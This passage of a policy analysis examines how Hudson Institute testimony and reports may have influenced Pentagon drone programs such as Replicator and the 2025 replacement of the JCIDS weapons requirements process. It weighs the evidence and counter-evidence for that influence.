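William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, focused less on tactics than on the Pentagon's buying and budgeting rules. He predicted that Replicator would fail unless the Pentagon exempted it from the normal ones. A major weapon takes about 11 years to go from the start of a program to first use, and Greenwalt added almost eight more for deciding to start the program and getting the money. Congress had created faster routes eight years earlier, but older bureaucratic requirements had made them less effective.

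This is a problem for Clark's plan too. His process would avoid long-range predictions of what the military will need, but several offices would still have to agree on problems, money and software. Greenwalt's history of earlier reforms gives some reason to doubt that they would agree quickly.

### Missiles, drones and the "hellscape"

Gallagher worried most that drones would take money from missiles. The Pentagon had said it needed no new funds for Replicator, and missile accounts are easy to take money from. Clark agreed that the country needed both and that neither should be funded by cutting the other. Then Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what he would put first if money were limited. Clark chose the drones, even if it meant buying "three or four or five or six" fewer missiles. He called them a hedge against an invasion of Taiwan. He and Dan Patt soon developed that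 idea into the hedge force.

Scharre would take the money from ground forces and older short-range fighter aircraft, not from missiles. Years of diverting money from missile accounts had made orders fluctuate so sharply that manufacturers struggled to expand when Ukraine needed help. Greenwalt and Gallagher wanted to use defense funds that expire before the Pentagon spends them, a total Gallagher put at $127 billion over a decade.

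Clark's own account of the battle supports Scharre's position. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, had spoken of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of drones, and Clark explained to members how this might work. The drones would slow the invasion fleet, and long-range missiles would then destroy the ships before they could land troops. In written answers after the hearing, he explained why the military should use several kinds of drones. The Chinese could sweep underwater drones like mines and shoot surface drones with guns, and small aerial drones would do little damage to a large troop transport. Together, the drones would force the fleet to activate its defenses, and the fleet's radar signals would help American missiles find it.

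So the drones can delay the fleet in the strait, but they depend on the missiles to destroy it. Cutting half a dozen missiles would hardly matter, but it would not pay for many drones either. A cut large enough to pay for thousands of drones could leave too few missiles to attack the delayed fleet.

Clark also got the hellscape idea from the military. He credited Paparo with it at the hearing, so his testimony alone doesn't show that Hudson influenced the Pentagon's later plans for drones in the strait.

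### What Replicator delivered

Clark was more favorable to Replicator in those written answers than he had been in person. He wrote that the program was starting with current problems and available equipment and was willing to change tactics to suit the machines, which was roughly what he had asked for. He still complained that the Defense Innovation Unit had not addressed who would train the operators or maintain the drones. He thought testing might be the hardest part, because nobody can test a drone thoroughly against tactics that are supposed to keep changing. He believed the Pentagon could manage it in two years if it relied mostly on simulations and used live trials to check the points where the simulations were weakest.

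By its August 2025 deadline, the program had delivered hundreds of drones rather than the thousands planned. This shortfall fits Clark's warning about production, although Scharre and Greenwalt had also told members that the Pentagon would struggle to move fast enough. It provides much less evidence about his main argument, because the Pentagon never had enough Replicator drones to find out whether numbers alone would trouble the Chinese.

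Officials did move in the direction Clark wanted on software. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit announced that it had chosen companies for two projects, one to help drones from different makers act as a team and the other to keep them in contact. This is weak evidence of Clark's influence, because anyone who buys drones from several companies will soon find that they don't work together, and Representative Rich McCormick had asked both Clark and Greenwalt about this problem.

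### The groups and commands that came after

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group succeeded Replicator. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked to raise the group's funding from $225 million to about $55 billion, roughly 240 times as much. Clark did not call for spending on that scale in his testimony to the subcommittee. Spending the money on software, experiments and varied drones would fit his advice, but he had warned against building a vast stock of similar drones.

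In October 2026, senior officials disclosed that a new task force inside Special Operations Command had absorbed the group (*Hegseth Pushes Autonomy and Defense Investment at AUSA 2026*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command will work on drones and robots across all the services, starting in late 2027 (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026).

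Clark complained in 2023 that nobody in the Pentagon managed this kind of work for all the services at once. A joint command is one way to fill that gap, but he had proposed giving the job to officials who already handled technology, purchasing and data, and letting existing commanders define the problems. The repeated reorganizations may also make it harder to build the steady process he had in mind.

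Two smaller changes are closer to his advice. One is a center the Navy set up in Virginia in September 2026 to work out how it will use uncrewed systems in battle. *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026) reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle expected it to bring "operational coherence" to the integration of drones. Caudle knew Clark's work, having credited him with influencing the Navy's Hedge Strategy. But he credited Clark for a different idea, and a navy acquiring many drones would need somewhere to develop tactics for them anyway.

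The military also introduced Task Force Easy, whose goal is "adaptation dominance" in drone technology, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*. That goal sounds a lot like Clark's slogan of adaptability over mass. But by 2026, American officers had watched years of rapid drone innovation in Ukraine and could have learned the importance of adapting quickly without a think tank. All three witnesses had already used the war to make that point in 2023.

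### Drones in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

In its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, the House Armed Services Committee pressed Navy leaders to deploy drone boats faster and develop a clear strategy for them, according to Williams (2026) in *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*. Clark had also wanted a clearer idea of how the military would use its drones, and he included surface vessels in his plan for the Taiwan Strait. But he had advised the committee in 2020 to allow several years between a prototype and serial production, and it now wanted to move faster. Ukraine's use of drone boats against Russia's navy is a more likely reason for the change than anything Clark said.

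The bill's provisions on a command for autonomous systems are as loosely connected to Clark's testimony as Hegseth's new command is. The bill's provisions on human judgment over the use of force are even less connected to it. The Pentagon already had rules on the subject in 2023, and Clark spoke of them as a difficulty that Replicator's programmers would have to solve, not as a proposal of his own.

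Senate appropriators supported both missiles and drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended almost $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, with munitions and drones among the priorities. It cited thin munitions stocks, exposed by military operations in 2026, and the slow use of lessons from modern battlefields. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republican majority, lists $47.2 billion for munitions, including $1.9 billion for new types such as low-cost cruise missiles. This is close to Clark's first answer in 2023, that the country should pay for both, and far from the trade he offered Khanna. Low-cost missiles also narrow the difference between the two options, since they provide some of the mass that Scharre wanted.

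Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the NDAA in July over objections to the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version a week later by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The bill was still not law on December 3, when Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining it with a stopgap funding measure before a December 11 shutdown deadline, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Lawmakers had also not agreed on a full-year defense budget, so the $55 billion for autonomous warfare remained a request.

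## The Pentagon's weapons requirements process: a 2025 Hudson report and its abolition

In 2021 Clark told Congress that JCIDS, the Pentagon's process for approving what new weapons must do, depended on too many guesses about future wars. In February 2025 Dan Patt, Clark's colleague at Hudson, and William Greenwalt, who had testified alongside Clark at the 2023 Replicator hearing, called on the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS. Six months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure, and two parts of its replacement have the names that Patt and Greenwalt had proposed.

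### How a weapon got through JCIDS

The Pentagon created JCIDS in 2003 so that the services would buy weapons that suited the whole military and worked together. It was one of three connected processes. JCIDS approved the need for a weapon, the acquisition system developed and bought it, and the budget process supplied the money.

Suppose the Navy could not track enemy submarines well enough in a particular strait. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the route its request would take:

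1. The Navy writes an Initial Capabilities Document. This compares what the Navy can do now with what it needs to do, and lists possible ways to close the gap.
2. Once the Navy settles on a solution, perhaps an uncrewed boat with sonar, it writes a Capability Development Document with measurable performance targets, quantities and dates.
3. It uploads each document to a Joint Staff database. A "gatekeeper" checks the format and content and decides who has to review it.
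4. Other offices comment, the Navy revises the document, and a specialist board examines it.
5. If the requirement matters to more than one service, it goes to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), which decides whether to "validate" it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chairs the council, and each service sends a general or admiral.

Even after validation, the Navy might not get the boat. Validation meant that the council accepted the need for it, but the Navy still had to find the money through the separate budget process, where the boat competed with everything else the service wanted.

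Congress had already tried to shrink the system. The fiscal 2017 NDAA limited the council to requirements that affect more than one service and left the services to approve the rest, and the Joint Staff revised JCIDS accordingly in 2018.

### What Patt and Greenwalt proposed

Hudson published *Required to Fail*, but only one of its two authors, Patt, worked there. Hudson's page for the report lists the other, Greenwalt, as a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute. He was previously a deputy undersecretary of defense and a senior staffer on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* wrongly places him at Hudson, which gives the institute more credit than it is due.

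The report blamed JCIDS for six "active harms." Greenwalt writes in *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here's what comes next* that the most damning was JCIDS's separation of needs from resources. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes several of the Hudson report's other complaints. Officers argued over formatting and definitions, and a single comment could hold up a document for months. Developers had to commit to detailed specifications before anyone had tried the idea in the field. Approved needs piled up because the process had no way to drop those that no longer mattered.

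In *The Pentagon's Joint Requirements Process Must Go*, Patt and Greenwalt give the F-35 as an example. Engineers found that the fighter's combat radius would be 584 nautical miles, six short of the approved figure, and senior officials spent nearly a year on this difference of about one percent.

Patt and Greenwalt's best-known claim is that JCIDS took more than 800 days (about 26 months) to approve a requirement. Their own breakdown of the stages adds up to between 8 and 25 months, and programs that finished the process in 2015 had spent an average of 17 months in it. So 800 days looks more like a slow case than a typical one, at least in the older data.

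The Joint Staff's guidance allowed 103 days for a review, but GAO found that officials had never measured how long reviews took and that their database did not match the services' records. None of the 12 documents GAO sampled got through in 103 days. The process was slow, but it accounts for only part of the wait for new weapons. GAO's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) puts the time from the start of a major program to its first usable capability at almost 12 years.

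Patt and Greenwalt wanted to replace JCIDS with a process in which the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American forces in the field, would name their most urgent problems. A small office would then test prototypes and existing equipment with real troops. If something worked, a central fund would help a service adopt it, which would encourage each service to take up ideas that also helped the others. Clark had recommended a similar process for Replicator in 2023.

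Defense News' *Burn it down* (2025) reported that the Hudson report drew inspiration from the Iraq War, when the Pentagon rushed mine-resistant vehicles to its troops. The effort succeeded, but the threat was obvious and the troops were already under attack. It is harder to know what to rush into production before a war starts.

### What the Pentagon did

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14265, ordering the Pentagon to review JCIDS to speed up acquisition. On August 20, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed the memo ending JCIDS, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version of the memo dated November 7, describes the new arrangements in detail.

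| | Patt and Greenwalt's report | The Pentagon's memo |
|---|---|---|
| JCIDS | Abolish it, with no transition period | Abolish it, with 120 days to withdraw its rules |
| Legal change | Amend the law and Pentagon directives together | Change the directives, and keep any approvals the law still requires |
| Starting point | "Operational imperatives" from the combatant commands | "Key Operational Problems" that the JROC ranks every year |
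| Office for experiments | Mission Engineering and Integration Activity | Same name |
| Fund for what works | Joint Acceleration Reserve | Same name, starting with the fiscal 2027 budget |
| Who steers the money | The existing budget process, with more say for the Joint Staff's analysts | A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board |

Under the new system, the Navy's submarine problem would first have to rank high on the JROC's list. The experiments office would then describe the problem to companies, test their boats alongside equipment the services already own, and report to the new board, which the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs run together. The board could recommend money from the reserve for the boat, and the Navy would then include it in its next budget request. In exceptional cases, the board can also recommend changing or ending a service's own requirement,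 which partly addresses the complaint that JCIDS never dropped anything.

The memo differs most from Patt and Greenwalt's proposal in who defines the problems. They wanted the combatant commands to do it, but the memo leaves the ranking to the JROC, whose members come from the services. The Joint Staff will still collect requests from the commands. Greenwalt also worried that the experiments office might lose touch with commanders because Hegseth and Feinberg put it under the Pentagon's technology and acquisition chiefs.

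Greenwalt described the reserve as money the Pentagon could spend in the current year. Under the memo, officials set the money aside while they prepare a future budget, so a successful prototype still has to wait for the next budget request and for Congress to approve it. Hegseth and Feinberg did not say how large the reserve would be. If it is small, the services will still decide almost everything through their ordinary budgets, and the link between needs and money will be weaker than the memo suggests.

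### Did the report cause the change?

In First Breakfast's *Dropping the Bomb on JCIDS*, which Hudson republished, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, wrote that "Bill and Dan got results." Palantir sells software to the Pentagon and stands to gain if the military buys commercial technology faster. Sankar's evidence is the order of events, with the report in February, the review in April and the closure in August. He doesn't describe how anyone in the Pentagon used the report. Greenwalt himself described a similarity, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the new setup "aligns quite nicely" with the report.

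The shared names are much better evidence. Defense News printed "Joint Acceleration Reserve" and "Mission Engineering and Integration Activity" on February 10, half a year before the memo. Two groups could easily come up with a fund and an office for experiments separately, but they would be unlikely to give them the same names. Whoever drafted the memo had probably read the report or spoken to its authors. The names could also have started inside the Pentagon, where both authors had worked, and reached the report from there. The memo doesn't mention Hudson.

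The decision to abolish JCIDS is harder to trace to the report because many people were already attacking the process. The report counted at least 10 attempts to reform it. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said "we're going to throw it away." In June 2024, *Modernizing Defense Requirements for the 21st Century* called it "fundamentally flawed" in ways that faster approvals would not fix.

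Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to put a streamlined requirements process in place by October 1, 2025, under section 811 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, reproduced in Wifcon's *Modernizing the Department of Defense Requirements Process*. The section came from the Senate's bill, according to Inside Defense, and required an interim report a year earlier. When Hegseth signed the memo, he had six weeks left to produce something new, whatever Hudson had published. But he could have met the deadline with an eleventh reform of JCIDS instead of abolishing it.

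The report therefore seems to have shaped the replacement more than the decision to abolish the old system. It may also have made doing so easier to defend, since Hegseth could point to a detailed alternative.

### Doubts about the new system

Most of the former officials who commented were pleased. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told Breaking Defense that JCIDS had added a lot of bureaucracy and very little value. Patt and Greenwalt had cited his lists of "operational imperatives" for the Air Force as a model, so he had some reason to like the new approach. Eric Felt, a former Air Force space acquisition official, said the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS. That is some evidence against JCIDS, but the Pentagon may have exempted the most urgent programs or those with the strongest backing, and they might have done well anyway.

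A serving official who spoke anonymously thought the Pentagon was losing a useful check. The JROC let each service see what the others were building, and without it a service might buy equipment that doesn't suit the joint force. The official cited the Army's purchase of small drones. If the Army means them for the Pacific, they won't be what commanders there need to operate over such long distances.

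The old council may not have restrained the services much, though. Kendall said its members "never met a military service requirement they didn't like." Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, a retired Air Force colonel and former Pentagon official, said the service vice chiefs backed one another's requirements in return for support for their own. If he is right, the new rules remove little oversight of the services. But the same vice chiefs now rank the military's problems, and they could trade support for those rankings in the same way.

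Gunzinger considered the new system an improvement, but he called it "a huge mistake" to leave out the Pentagon's policy office, which writes the National Defense Strategy. The memo tells the JROC to base its list on that strategy, but the policy office has no guaranteed seat on the board that decides what to fund.

In a report on how the Pentagon could compete better with China, CNAS (2019) argued that the department's decision-making systems were not "irreparably broken" and that starting again would be impractical. Closing JCIDS proved practical, but the warning applies better to its replacement, because the new board has to work within a budget process that Hegseth and Feinberg left in place. Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was confident that the change would speed things up but said faster requirements would be worth little unless acquisition was also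 reformed.

### What Congress wrote into law

The memo could not remove approvals that the law required. Congress dealt with these in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Section 1811 changes the JROC's role. The council will stop validating the services' requirements and will identify and rank joint operational problems instead, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*. The act also creates "portfolio acquisition executives," who each manage a group of related programs.

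This is the legal change Patt and Greenwalt had asked for, but senators had started on it first. *Analysis of Section 202* describes an earlier bill, the FoRGED Act, that would have taken away the council's power to approve and validate requirements. Senator Roger Wicker, who became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, introduced it in the Congress that ended in January 2025, a month before *Required to Fail* came out. The idea of having the council rank problems also appeared in the committee's July 2025 draft, according to its *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, so the Pentagon could have taken that part of its August memo from the Senate.

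Hudson was in touch with the people writing these bills. A reform paper from Senator Wicker's office in late 2024 links to Hudson's website. In June 2025 Hudson hosted the two leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, to discuss their acquisition bill, which Smith said was aimed at "blowing up the system," according to Defense Daily's *Smith* (2025). Greenwalt's 2023 testimony, in which he blamed older requirements for undermining Congress's faster buying routes, is another possible source for the law, though Wicker's earlier bill is a more direct one.

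The House version would have gone further on organization by creating a directorate to weigh technologies and costs for the deputy secretary. Congressional officials hoped to cut the 800 days to about five months. Field (2025) notes in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* that negotiators dropped some of the more ambitious House and Senate reforms from the final act, and that the act's effect will depend on how the Pentagon carries it out.

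The services had until summer 2026 at the latest to give Feinberg detailed plans for reforming their own requirements processes, which matter more now that the services approve most of their own weapons. The Joint Acceleration Reserve was due to start with the fiscal 2027 budget. In early December 2026, Congress had still not agreed on full-year defense funding for fiscal 2027, so any project the reserve had added to the request was still unfunded.
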